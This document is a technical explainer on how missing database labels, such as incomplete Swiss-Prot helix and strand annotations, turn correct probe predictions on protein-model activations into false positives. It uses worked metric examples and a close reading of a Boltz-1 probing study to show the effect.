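# Scoring probes against incomplete labels: how correct but unannotated predictions become false positives

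## Probes, annotation databases and what an absent label means

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained to predict a concept from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the activations must carry information about the concept. Researchers use probes and related tools to find out what a model has learned that its output does not show directly.

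A probe is scored on how well its predictions agree with a set of labels, so its score depends on the labels as well as on the network. In biology, the labels often come from a database that contains only some of the true instances of a concept. A probe can then detect a real instance that is missing from the database, and the usual scoring method counts that correct prediction as a false positive. Enough of these can give a good probe a poor score, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

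Proteins offer a convenient example of this. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Parts of the chain fold into regular local shapes, mainly helices (spirals) and strands (extended stretches that line up side by side into sheets). The irregular remainder is called coil. Together these shapes make up the protein's secondary structure, and "this residue lies in a helix" is a typical concept for a probe.

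### Activations, probes and SAE features

A protein language model such as ESM-2 takes a sequence of residues as input. ESM-2 learned from sequences alone, by predicting the roughly 15% of residues hidden during training from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). Each layer produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each residue. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) uses a small version of ESM-2 with six layers and 320 numbers per vector. A protein of 300 residues therefore has 300 vectors at each layer, and labeling it for a concept such as helix means answering 300 yes-or-no questions, one per residue. Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms, also has per-residue vectors.

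A logistic probe multiplies each number in a residue's vector *x* by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The researcher picks a threshold, and every residue whose value is above it becomes a positive prediction. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate probe for each concept and each layer. They divided their proteins into five groups, trained on four and scored on the fifth, in rotation. They kept all residues from a protein in the same group, which matters because neighbouring residues in a chain have much in common.

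Single neurons are harder to interpret than probes, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active units out of many:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction in activation space, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is how strongly unit *i*, an SAE feature, is active on this residue. Most *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero for any one residue. Simon and Zou's autoencoders turned 320 numbers into 10,240 features per layer.

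A probe needs labels for both training and scoring, so a true helix with no label can serve as an incorrect negative example in training and later make a correct prediction look like an error. An SAE trains without labels, and the researcher then compares each feature with each concept in a database to find the best match. To get yes-or-no predictions, Simon and Zou scaled every feature from 0 to 1, tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, and kept the one that scored best for each feature-concept pair.

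### Precision, recall and a ten-residue protein

A true positive is a positive prediction on a residue that has the label. A false positive is a positive prediction on a residue without it, and a false negative is a labelled residue that the probe missed. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of labelled residues that the probe found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

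F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a hypothetical protein of ten residues, residues 3 to 8 form a helix and the other four are coil. The database labels only residues 3 and 4 as helix. Its completeness, the share of true instances that carry a label, is therefore two in six, or 0.33.

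A perfect probe flags all six helix residues. Two have labels and count as true positives; the other four are also correct, but count as false positives because they have no labels. Precision is 2/6, or 0.33. Recall is 2/2, or 1.0, because the probe found every labelled residue. F1 is 0.5.

On the same protein, probe B flags the two labelled residues and all four coil residues, while probe C flags only the two labelled residues.

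| Probe | Residues flagged | Precision, recall, F1 against the two labels | Precision, recall, F1 against the true helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 3–8 | 0.33, 1.0, 0.50 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| B | 1–4, 9, 10 | 0.33, 1.0, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| C | 3, 4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.33, 0.50 |

Probes A and B score the same against the database, although all of A's unlabelled predictions are right and all of B's are wrong. Probe C, which misses two thirds of the helix, scores highest.

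### How Swiss-Prot labels come about

Many studies of protein models take their labels from Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt. According to UniProt's *User Manual* (2025), curators draw on papers that report new sequences, review articles, outside experts and computational analyses that they have evaluated. They label positions in the sequence, recording for example that a residue binds zinc or that residues 27 to 128 form a cadherin domain (a domain is a section of the chain with a characteristic fold). The evidence listed for some labels is a published experiment, while for others, including many domain labels, it is a rule that recognises the domain from its sequence. Proteins that the curators have not yet reviewed are kept in a separate, computer-annotated section called TrEMBL.

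Most true instances have no label mainly because experiments are expensive. Anton, Kasif and colleagues (2014), in *Objective*, contrasted the cheap, fast sequencing of genes with the slow, expensive work of finding out what any one gene's product does. They examined 3.3 million genes from more than a thousand microbes and could document an experimentally determined function for 13,665 of the proteins, or 0.4%. Those counts are twelve years old, but the article also contains a second, less dated reason, which is that databases can lack results that laboratories already have. The team guessed that more than 50,000 proteins had been experimentally characterised. If so, most of them were missing from the team's database of documented functions.

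Swiss-Prot's statistics show gaps even in entries that curators have worked on. Of the 576,073 entries in the November 2026 release, 260,819 describe a chemical reaction that the protein catalyses, but only 108,030 label any active-site residue, meaning one directly involved in catalysis (UniProt, 2026). At least 152,789 proteins described as catalysts therefore have no labelled active site. Some of them may work without a residue that curators would mark, but that seems unlikely for most. If a probe correctly identified the unlabelled active sites, each residue it found would be scored as a false positive.

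### Helix and strand labels are different

According to UniProt, secondary structure labels exist only for proteins whose three-dimensional structure is known from experiment. UniProt takes the atomic coordinates from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of such structures, and uses an algorithm called DSSP to assign helix, strand and turn. Jedryszek and colleagues describe Swiss-Prot's helix and strand labels as a record of experimentally curated regions, but the process is more mechanical by UniProt's account.

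Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander published DSSP in 1983. According to PDB-REDO, the project that hosts the software, DSSP looks for characteristic patterns of hydrogen bonds and geometry in the coordinates and gives each residue a one-letter code. UniProt merges three types of helix into one label and two types of strand into another. It labels hydrogen-bonded turns separately and does not label bends.

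The meaning of a missing helix label depends on the protein. According to the UniProt manual, if UniProt has processed an experimental structure for the protein, a residue without a helix, strand or turn label is in a loop or random coil, so the missing label is evidence that the residue is not in a helix. If no experimental structure exists, a missing label is not evidence either way. The second group is far larger, since only 35,888 entries (6.2%) have any helix label and 33,534 (5.8%) have any strand label. Labels are mostly missing from whole proteins, rather than from part of a helix as in the toy example.

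The first group has exceptions too. UniProt gives no secondary structure when the PDB file has only one atom position per residue, or when the structure comes from nuclear magnetic resonance and contains several alternative sets of coordinates. An experimental structure may also cover only part of the chain. For human granzyme A, the manual's sample entry, the two listed crystal structures start at residue 29, so a missing helix label on residue 10 is not evidence for or against a helix there.

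Running DSSP on a structure gives dense labels, meaning a value for every residue, usually simplified to helix, strand or coil. Structures are now easy to get, because 97% of Swiss-Prot entries link to a predicted one in the AlphaFold database. The sparse and dense labels for secondary structure both come from DSSP, but they differ in coverage and in whether the coordinates came from an experiment or a prediction.

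Dense labels can also be disputed. UniProt warns that the ends of helices and strands commonly shift by one residue, especially in lower-resolution structures. Some residues even switch between helix, strand and loop. PDBe-KB, a resource that pools the PDB's structures of each protein, gives the example of a residue in the human retinoic acid receptor alpha that is helical in 75% of structures, strand in 16.7% and loop in the rest. A dense label describes one particular structure, but it still records a result, which an empty database field often does not.

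### Two readings of an absent label

Closed-world scoring counts every unlabelled item as a negative. It is the default in this field, and papers often use it without saying so. *RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model trained to fold proteins, states it explicitly. Its researchers matched SAE features to Swiss-Prot labels on 100,000 proteins, counted each missing annotation as a negative, and concluded that their scores are lower bounds. That conclusion holds only under some conditions, since probe C scores 1.0 when its true F1 is 0.5.

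On the open-world reading, an absent label means "unknown". The data then contain some known positives and no known negatives, which statisticians call positive-unlabelled data. Recall on the labelled residues is unchanged, but precision becomes a range. Two of the perfect probe's six predictions are right and four are unresolved, so its precision could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.0. Probe B has the same range. A range is less satisfying than a single score, but two labels can't establish anything more precise. It narrows only when someone checks the unlabelled predictions by other means.

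Neither reading suits a whole database. The closed-world reading is nearly right for helices in a protein with a complete experimental structure, but indefensible for the active site of an enzyme that no laboratory has studied. Most benchmarks combine both kinds of case in one score.

### Recall per domain

Many of the scores in this literature use a modified recall, which also affects the balance between precision and recall. Simon and Zou introduced it because database labels are often much broader than SAE features. Their feature f/7653 fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, the part of certain enzymes that cuts and rejoins DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, the feature found its target every time and had perfect precision. Its ordinary recall was only 0.011, because each domain is hundreds of residues long and the label covers all of them.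 This gives an F1 of about 0.02.

Their remedy was to keep precision per residue and to compute recall per domain:

$$\text{per-domain recall} = \frac{\text{labelled domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all labelled domains}}$$

Feature f/7653 hits two residues in every domain, so its per-domain recall and F1 are both 1.0. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and Jedryszek and colleagues adopted the same mixed metric. *ProtSAE* (2025) kept ordinary recall, so its F1 values are not comparable with the others.

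Measuring recall per domain solves a real problem, but it treats the two kinds of error unequally. Each wrongly flagged residue still lowers precision, while a missed residue does not lower recall as long as the probe flags another one in the same domain. Suppose that every label is present and correct, that 30% of residues lie in helices, and that each helix is ten residues long and counts as one domain. A probe that flags one residue in five at random has a precision of 0.30 and an ordinary recall of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.24. The chance that it misses all ten residues of a helix is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.11, so its per-domain recall is 0.89 and its F1 rises to 0.45. The effect is weaker for real probes, which make errors in clusters, and it disappears for concepts that occupy a single residue.

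This metric therefore tends to produce high recall and low precision even with perfect labels. Jedryszek and colleagues found that pattern in most of their Boltz-1 results, with strand scored against DSSP as the consistent exception, which led them to ask whether missing labels were the cause. The pattern alone could not answer that, so they had to look up each apparent false positive in a denser set of labels.

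## Boltz-1: one set of activations scored against sparse and dense labels

Boltz-1 is an openly available structure predictor of the same type as AlphaFold 3. Its trunk, a stack of 48 layers called the Pairformer, builds a description of the protein from its sequence, and a diffusion module generates the coordinates of the atoms. Since the model outputs a structure, its activations almost certainly contain information about helices and strands, so a low score for either concept needs to be explained.

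Jedryszek and colleagues probed both parts of the model. They compared sparse and dense labels on the trunk, whose vectors have 384 numbers.

### The probes and the three sets of labels

The team used the same training recipe for every concept and layer, without tuning, so neither kind of label benefited from more careful fitting. The recipe gives the rarer class extra weight. For instance, when 6% of residues have a helix label, one labelled residue counts as much as 15 unlabelled ones.

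To score a probe, the researchers pooled its outputs on the held-out proteins, tried a fixed set of percentile thresholds and kept the best F1. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags the top tenth of residues regardless of their output values, so the score measures how well the probe ranks residues. It slightly overstates how well a finished classifier would perform, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the threshold and to calculate F1.

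The labels came from Swiss-Prot, from DSSP run on AlphaFold's predicted structures, and from DSSP run on the structures that Boltz-1 itself predicted.

| Labels | Proteins | Residues | Helix residues | Strand residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Prot | 99 | 44,968 | 2,810 (6.2%) | 2,033 (4.5%) |
| DSSP, AlphaFold structures | 393 | 154,299 | 56,977 (36.9%) | 18,449 (12.0%) |
| DSSP, Boltz-1 structures | 486 | 196,136 | 98,574 (50.3%) | 24,706 (12.6%) |

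Only 23 of the 99 Swiss-Prot proteins have any helix labels, and only 23 have any strand labels. This fits UniProt's practice of assigning secondary structure only where an experimental structure exists. If the 23 proteins with helix labels are of average length, about 27% of their residues are labeled as helix, which is not far below the 37% in the AlphaFold set. Most of the missing helices are therefore in the other 76 proteins.

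### A gap of 0.44 for helix and 0.50 for strand

The best trunk layer reached an F1 of 0.85 for helix and 0.83 for strand against the DSSP labels from AlphaFold structures. Against Swiss-Prot, the best layer reached 0.41 for helix and 0.33 for strand. A researcher with only the Swiss-Prot scores might reasonably conclude that Boltz-1 represents secondary structure poorly, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

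Some technical explanations for the low scores are easy to dismiss. Misaligned labels, such as labels shifted by one residue, would lower any score, but probes for amino acid identity scored almost 1.0 throughout the trunk. Other Swiss-Prot concepts also scored well on the same 99 proteins. At the trunk's output, F1 was 0.86 for disordered regions (stretches with no stable shape) and 0.76 for signal peptides (short segments that direct a protein to be exported from the cell). Only 22 of the proteins have signal peptides, so a small number of labelled proteins does not force a low score.

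The team checked whether related proteins in the training and test groups had inflated the dense scores. Only 18 of the 486 proteins had a counterpart in the training data with more than 30% identical residues, which is too few to raise a score from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Looking up the apparent false positives

Jedryszek and colleagues then looked up the DSSP states of the apparent false positives, which were residues that a probe flagged but that had no Swiss-Prot label. According to DSSP, 90% of the apparent false positives for helix were in helices (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%), and 61% of those for strand were in strands (55 to 66%).

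These percentages are informative only next to a base rate, because a probe that flagged residues at random would also hit some unlabelled helices. Helices are common, and most of them have no label. DSSP classifies 36% of all residues as helix and 10% as strand, and these are the base rates. If the helix probe had no information, about 36% of its apparent false positives would have been real helices.

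The helix probe's apparent false positives were thus 2.5 times as likely to be helices as residues in general. This ratio is the lift, or fold enrichment. For strand the lift was higher, at 6.1, even though a smaller share of the predictions were correct, because strands are rarer and so harder to predict correctly by chance. A probe can do well on lift, which measures how far it beats chance, and only moderately on the percentage of correct predictions, or the reverse.

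Strictly, the comparison should use the base rate among unlabelled residues, since every apparent false positive is unlabelled. If the reported rates cover all residues, excluding the labelled ones lowers the rates to about 32% and 6%, which would make the probes look slightly better.

### Correcting the precision

The audit also gives a way to correct the measured precision. Let *p* be the precision against the sparse labels and *a* the share of apparent false positives that the dense labels show to be correct. Out of *N* flagged residues, *pN* have a label and (1 − *p*)*N* do not. Of the unlabelled ones, *a*(1 − *p*)*N* are correct. Adding the two groups of correct predictions and dividing by *N* gives

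$$\text{corrected precision} = p + (1 - p)\,a$$

Suppose a helix probe flags 1,000 residues and has a measured precision of 0.25, a figure made up for illustration. Then 250 residues have a label and 750 do not. At the audit's rate of 90%, 675 of those 750 are helices, so the corrected precision is 925/1,000, or 0.925. With the audit's confidence interval, the range is 0.87 to 0.96. The corrected precision of a strand probe with the same measured precision would be 0.71.

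The base rate does not appear in the formula. Subtracting it would be a mistake, because a prediction that matches a real helix by chance is still correct. The formula does not overrate a useless probe either, because a probe that flags at random gets a corrected precision close to the overall share of helices.

The formula assumes that every labelled prediction is correct, that the audited residues are typical of all the apparent false positives, and that the audit and the measured precision use the same layer and threshold. Labels need not be missing at random, because the audit examines the unlabelled predictions directly.

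For helix, the corrected precision depends very little on the measured precision. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an F1 of 0.41 requires a measured precision of at least 0.26. Recall was higher than precision in these results, except for strand scored against DSSP, so the measured precision for helix was at most 0.41. Across that range, the corrected precision stays between 0.93 and 0.94. The same reasoning for strand gives a measured precision between 0.20 and 0.33 and a corrected precision between 0.69 and 0.74.

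### How much of the gap missing labels account for

F1 also depends on recall, which the audit does not measure. A rough estimate is still possible if the probe's recall on labelled helices is the same as its recall on all helices. For any assumed recall *R*, the reported F1 fixes the measured precision:

$$p = \frac{F1 \cdot R}{2R - F1}$$

Correcting this precision and recomputing F1 gives the values below. The middle row uses a recall of 0.74, which Jedryszek and colleagues report for their trunk probes overall. The other two rows use different recalls to show how much the result depends on this value.

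| Assumed recall | Helix: measured precision → corrected | Helix: corrected F1 | Strand: measured precision → corrected | Strand: corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 → 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.74 | 0.28 → 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.21 → 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 → 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.20 → 0.69 | 0.78 |
| *F1 against DSSP* | | *0.85* | | *0.83* |

At a recall of 0.74, missing labels account for over nine tenths of the helix gap and about three quarters of the strand gap. The helix estimate matches the DSSP score at a plausible recall, so missing labels may well explain the whole helix gap. The strand estimate stays below the DSSP score, reaching only 0.81 even with perfect recall, although the top of the audit's confidence interval would bring it to 0.84. Something else probably contributes to the strand gap.

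### Layers, thresholds and training labels

The sparse and dense scores are each the best over the trunk's layers, so they may come from different layers as well as use different labels. The difference in layers cannot have created the gap. At the trunk's output, the dense scores are 0.85 for helix and 0.82 for strand, almost equal to their best values, while the Swiss-Prot scores can be no higher than 0.41 and 0.33. The gap at that layer is therefore about as wide or wider.

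Each set of labels was scored at the threshold that suited it best, so the low Swiss-Prot scores do not come from a threshold chosen for other labels. But the sparse and dense scores can therefore describe different sets of flagged residues, even if the probe is the same.

It is less clear whether the probe is the same. The abstract refers to "the same probes", which suggests that the team trained one probe per concept and scored it twice. But the appendix describes an independent probe for each concept, and its label counts treat Swiss-Prot helix and DSSP helix as different concepts. A follow-up on the same model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), also lists them separately.

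If the probes were trained separately, the Swiss-Prot probe learned from labels that marked most true helices as negative. The gap would then reflect both a worse probe and an unfair score.

The helix F1 of 0.41 is some evidence that the probe favoured labelled helices over unlabelled ones. If 36% of residues in the 99 proteins are helix, Swiss-Prot labels only about one helix residue in six. A detector that found every helix residue and nothing else would then have a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.17 against those labels, for an F1 of 0.29. A probe can score higher than that only if it favours the labelled helices.

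The most likely way for it to do so is by training on the Swiss-Prot labels. Because the labels are present or absent for whole proteins, the probe could have partly learned to distinguish proteins with an experimental structure from the rest. Another possibility is that such proteins have clearer helices, which any probe would rank highly. With only 23 labelled proteins, the choice of layer and threshold could also have added a few hundredths by chance.

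By the same reasoning, Swiss-Prot's strand labels are between a third and a half complete, so a perfect detector would have an F1 of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The strand probe scored 0.33, well below that, so it must have made real errors or missed many strands.

A separate check suggests that the activations themselves are not the cause of the low strand precision. On 97 held-out proteins, Jedryszek and colleagues found that probes trained on dense labels had a precision of 0.93 for strand and 0.98 for helix. The corrected strand precision of around 0.7 is much lower. A stricter threshold could explain part of the difference, but training on sparse labels is at least as plausible a cause.

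The audit still holds even if the helix probe learned from poor labels, because nine in ten of the probe's apparent false positives were helices. But the gap of 0.44 does not cleanly measure how much missing labels lower the score of one fixed probe. To measure that, the team would need to train a probe on dense labels and score its predictions, at one layer and on the same proteins, against both the sparse and the dense labels.

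### The control with Boltz-1's own structures

AlphaFold and Boltz-1 sometimes predict different structures for the same protein. A probe could then correctly detect a helix that Boltz-1 goes on to predict, and the AlphaFold-based labels would count it as an error. Jedryszek and colleagues reasoned that if such disagreements caused the large gap, the scores should change dramatically when the labels came from Boltz-1's own structures.

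The scores changed only a little. Helix F1 rose by 0.06 to 0.08 at every depth in both parts of the model, and strand and coil scored slightly better on the AlphaFold labels. Disagreement between the two models changes the scores by less than 0.1, so it cannot account for a gap of 0.44.

Even this small rise may overstate the disagreement. Helix covers 50% of residues in the Boltz-1 set and 37% in the AlphaFold set, and common concepts are easier to score well on. A probe that flagged every residue would get a helix F1 of 0.67 on the Boltz-1 labels and 0.54 on the AlphaFold labels.

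The control compares one set of predicted structures with another, so it cannot show how often both differ from the real protein. Scores against Boltz-1's own structures also measure something slightly different from scores against Swiss-Prot labels. They measure whether the activations contain the structure that the model will output, which may be incorrect.

### Errors in the dense labels

If the coordinates come from a prediction, DSSP will faithfully label any mistakes in them.

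AlphaFold 2 occasionally predicts a helix or strand where the protein has a loop, an irregular segment between helices and strands. *Benchmarking the Accuracy of AlphaFold 2 in Loop Structure Prediction* examined 31,650 loops containing 212,630 residues. In AlphaFold 2's predictions of these loops, DSSP assigned 2.28% of the residues to a helix or strand, and 88.5% of those to a helix. An error rate of about 2% would hardly change the audit if the errors were scattered at random.

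Boltz-1 and AlphaFold both learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, so they could wrongly predict a helix in the same places. A probe on Boltz-1 would flag those residues, and the AlphaFold-based labels would count them as correct. These shared mistakes would make the 90% figure too high, though probably only slightly.

Errors in the opposite direction are also possible. The Boltz-1 set has 93 more proteins than the AlphaFold set and about 42,000 more residues, yet it has about 6,000 fewer coil residues. If the larger set contains the smaller one, as seems likely, thousands of residues are coil in AlphaFold's structures but helix or strand in Boltz-1's. For helix, 10% of the apparent false positives remained errors, and some of these could be helices in the structure that Boltz-1 was about to output.

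The definition of secondary structure is another source of disagreement. DSSP uses a cut-off to decide whether a hydrogen bond exists. *The Future of Protein Secondary Structure Prediction Was Invented by Oleg Ptitsyn* gives the example of a 3.50 ångström limit, under which a distance of 3.49 counts as a bond and one of 3.51 does not. This helps explain why the ends of helices and strands can shift between structures. Another program, STRIDE, finds slightly more helix and strand than DSSP in the same experimental structures. The two agree on 94.7% of assignments, according to *Prediction of structural features and application to outer membrane protein identification*.

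Uncertainty about where a segment ends affects strands far more than helices, because strands are shorter. In the AlphaFold set, the average unbroken run is 3.6 residues for strands and 12 for helices. Suppose a probe finds every unlabelled strand but overshoots by one residue at each end. It would then flag about 5.6 residues per strand, and two of them (36%) would be wrong. With the same overshoot on helices, 14% of the flagged residues would be wrong.

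The audit's error shares were 39% for strand and 10% for helix. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that many of the remaining strand errors could be next to real strands rather than in unrelated parts of the protein. Sorting the errors by their distance from the nearest strand would test this. If most were one residue away, the strand probe would be detecting strands well but slightly misplacing their boundaries, and 61% would understate its performance.

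### The conclusion that Jedryszek and colleagues draw

The team attributes the gap to "SwissProt under-annotation, not decoder failure". For helix, the audit, the base rate and the control with Boltz-1's own structures all support this well, and the corrected precision is above 0.9 regardless of the measured precision. For strand, the claim is too strong. Missing labels explain most of the gap, but about two in five apparent false positives are still errors according to DSSP, and the probe may have learned less from its sparse labels than it could have from dense ones.

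Their abstract also describes scores against Swiss-Prot as lower bounds. The dense scores are higher for these two concepts, but whether Swiss-Prot scores are lower bounds in general depends on which instances lack labels.

Jedryszek and colleagues recommend that studies using sparse biological labels control for missing ones whenever possible. They could do so for helix and strand because dense labels were available, but the 90% and 61% don't necessarily apply to their other concepts. One of these is the disulfide bond, a link between two amino acids called cysteines. The trunk probe's F1 for disulfide bonds was 0.43, about the same as for helix against Swiss-Prot. The 1,179 residues with this label form 25 unbroken runs averaging 47 residues, so the label seems to cover the whole stretch between the two cysteines, even though most of those residues are not part of any bond. The low score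 could come from labels that cover too much, missing labels or a weak probe, and an audit of the unlabelled predictions would reveal only some of these problems.

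## What missing labels do to each metric, and when a score is a lower bound

Whether a score against sparse labels is too low depends on which instances lack a label. The calculation is simplest when every true instance is equally likely to be labelled. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, called this the "selected completely at random" assumption, and most methods for positive-unlabelled data build on it. Few databases satisfy it, but it gives exact formulas to start from.

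### Precision, recall and F1 under uniformly missing labels

Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 items are true instances of a concept, and a database labels a random 300 of them, so its completeness *c* is 0.3. A predictor flags 860 items, and 800 of them are true instances, so its true precision *p* is 0.93 and its true recall *r* is 0.80.

Since the labels are a random sample, about 30% of the 800 correct predictions have one, which makes 240. Measured recall is 240/300, or 0.80, the same as true recall. Measured precision is 240/860, or 0.28, which is 0.3 times the true precision. In general:

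$$\text{measured recall} = r \qquad \text{measured precision} = cp \qquad \text{measured } F1 = \frac{2cpr}{cp + r}$$

The predictor's true F1 is 0.86, and its measured F1 is 0.41.

These formulas give averages over the random samples of labels the database could have contained. A particular sample can differ from the average, especially if it is small. With 30 labelled instances instead of 300, the standard error of measured recall would be about 0.07. If labels are present or absent for whole proteins, the number of labelled proteins matters more than the number of labelled residues.

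Writing F1 with reciprocals makes it easier to see where the loss comes from:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured } F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{cp} + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Missing labels affect only the first term. When *c* is small, that term is much larger than the second, so measured F1 is close to 2*cp*. The score then depends almost entirely on precision, and finding more of the instances raises it very little.

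A perfect predictor has *p* = *r* = 1, so its measured F1 is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

| Completeness *c* | Measured F1 of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |

The ceiling exceeds 0.5 only if more than a third of the instances have labels. It applies to every predictor, because measured F1 rises with both *p* and *r*. A score well above the ceiling therefore means that the estimate of *c* is wrong, or that the predictor detects labelled instances at a higher rate than unlabelled ones, as the Boltz-1 helix probe seems to have done.

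### Lift

Lift is precision divided by the base rate. In the example, the base rate is 20% counting all instances and 6% counting only labelled ones. The true lift is 0.93/0.20, or 4.65, and the measured lift is 0.279/0.06, also 4.65. The two are equal because missing labels multiply both precision and the base rate by *c*, which cancels.

This makes lift attractive for sparse labels, but lift is hard to compare between concepts because its maximum is 1 divided by the concept's prevalence (the share of all items that are true instances). A lift of 4.65 is nearly perfect at a prevalence of 20%, where the maximum is 5, but poor at 1%, where the maximum is 100. Sparse labels don't give the prevalence, so lift alone doesn't show how close a predictor is to perfect.

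### AUROC

Another common score, which does not depend on a threshold, is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Random outputs give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Closed-world scoring compares labelled instances with all unlabelled items. Let *a* be the share of true instances among those unlabelled items, whether or not the predictor flags them. A labelled instance meets a real negative with probability 1 − *a* and wins at the true rate. With probability *a* it meets an unlabelled instance of the same concept, and under uniformly missing labels it wins half the time. So

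$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1 - a)\cdot\text{true AUROC} + \frac{a}{2}$$

At *a* = 0.36, the base rate for helices in the Boltz-1 audit, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.79, and a perfect one would score 0.82.

The share *a* follows from completeness and prevalence. If π is the prevalence, the unlabelled instances make up (1 − *c*)π of all items, and the unlabelled items as a whole make up 1 − *c*π. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the resulting formula:

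$$a = \frac{(1 - c)\,\pi}{1 - c\pi}$$

For a rare concept, *a* is tiny even if most instances lack a label. With a prevalence of 1% and a completeness of 0.3, *a* is 0.007, and an AUROC of 0.95 falls only to 0.947. F1 in the first example would still fall from 0.86 to 0.41, since its formula does not contain the prevalence. Missing labels therefore lower AUROC much less than F1 for rare concepts, but AUROC is also a lenient score for them. At 1% prevalence, a predictor that finds 80% of the instances and flags 5% of the negatives is correct in only 14% of its positive predictions.

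Missing labels can lower scores severely when a concept is common. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) used 20,000 positives and 20,000 negatives but kept the labels of only 1,000 positives, so 49% of the unlabelled set was positive. Under closed-world scoring, which counts unlabelled examples as negatives, a perfect model would have an AUROC of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.10 here.

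### False labels among the positives

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, extended the AUROC relation to databases that contain wrong labels as well as missing ones. If *b* is the share of labelled items that really are instances, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (b - a)\cdot\text{true AUROC} + \frac{1 - (b - a)}{2}$$

With no false labels, *b* is 1 and this formula reduces to the earlier one. If one label in ten is false and *a* is still 0.36, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.74 instead of 0.79. Missing and false labels both pull the score towards 0.5. Jain and his co-authors proved that the measured AUROC is too low whenever it is above 0.5 and the labels contain either kind of error.

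They tested the relation on twelve data sets with known labels. They marked up to 1,000 examples as positive, treated the rest as unlabelled, and in some runs made 5% or 25% of the positive labels false. The measured AUROC was consistently too low, and false labels lowered it further. In the Bank data set, 9.5% of the unlabelled examples were positive. The true AUROC was 0.884, from which the formula predicts a measured value of 0.848. The measured value was 0.842, and the small difference may arise because the true figure comes from a model trained on complete labels. With 5% false labels, the measured value fell to 0.819.

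Correcting the measured AUROC with the known values of *a* and *b* brought it very close to the true AUROC, and estimates of *a* and *b* worked about as well. But the proof assumes the false labels are a random sample of the negatives. A good predictor gives random negatives a low output, so these labels lower its measured AUROC.

False labels that follow a pattern can instead raise a score. Suppose one of the sequence rules behind Swiss-Prot's domain labels wrongly identifies some other sequence as the domain, and a probe responds to the same misleading pattern. The probe's errors would then match the database's and count as true positives, so even precision could be too high.

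### Which scores are lower bounds

Suppose now that no label is false, but that labels can be missing in any pattern. For a fixed set of predictions, let

- *F* be the number of flagged items,
- *L* the number of labelled instances, of which the predictor flagged *T*,
- *M* the number of instances with no label, of which it flagged *H*.

Measured precision is *T*/*F* and true precision is (*T* + *H*)/*F*. Because *H* cannot be negative, measured precision is never higher than true precision, whichever instances lack labels.

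Recall has no such guarantee. It is *T*/*L* on the labelled instances and (*T* + *H*)/(*L* + *M*) on all of them. Measured recall is too high if the predictor finds a smaller share of the unlabelled instances than of the labelled ones.

F1 combines a score that can only be too low with one that can err in either direction. In terms of counts,

$$\text{measured } F1 = \frac{2T}{F + L} \qquad \text{true } F1 = \frac{2(T + H)}{F + L + M} = \frac{2T + 2H}{(F + L) + M}$$

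Completing the labels adds 2*H* to the numerator and *M* to the denominator. Adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions always gives a value between the two, so the true F1 lies between the measured F1 and 2*H*/*M*. It is higher than the measured F1 exactly when 2*H*/*M* is. Dividing by two gives the condition:

$$\text{measured } F1 \text{ is too low} \iff \frac{H}{M} > \frac{\text{measured } F1}{2}$$

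*H*/*M* is the predictor's recall on the missing instances. The measured F1 is a lower bound only if that recall is at least half of it.

In the first example, the measured F1 was 0.41. For this to be a lower bound on the true F1, the predictor had to find at least 21% of the 700 unlabelled instances, or about 145, and it found 560. When labels are missing uniformly, the condition always holds, because half of F1 is *pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is less than *r*.

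A low measured F1 is a safer lower bound than a high one. A measured F1 of 0.90 is a lower bound only if the predictor finds at least 45% of the instances with missing labels. A measured F1 of 1.0 is always too high if any labels are missing, because the predictor flagged only labelled instances.

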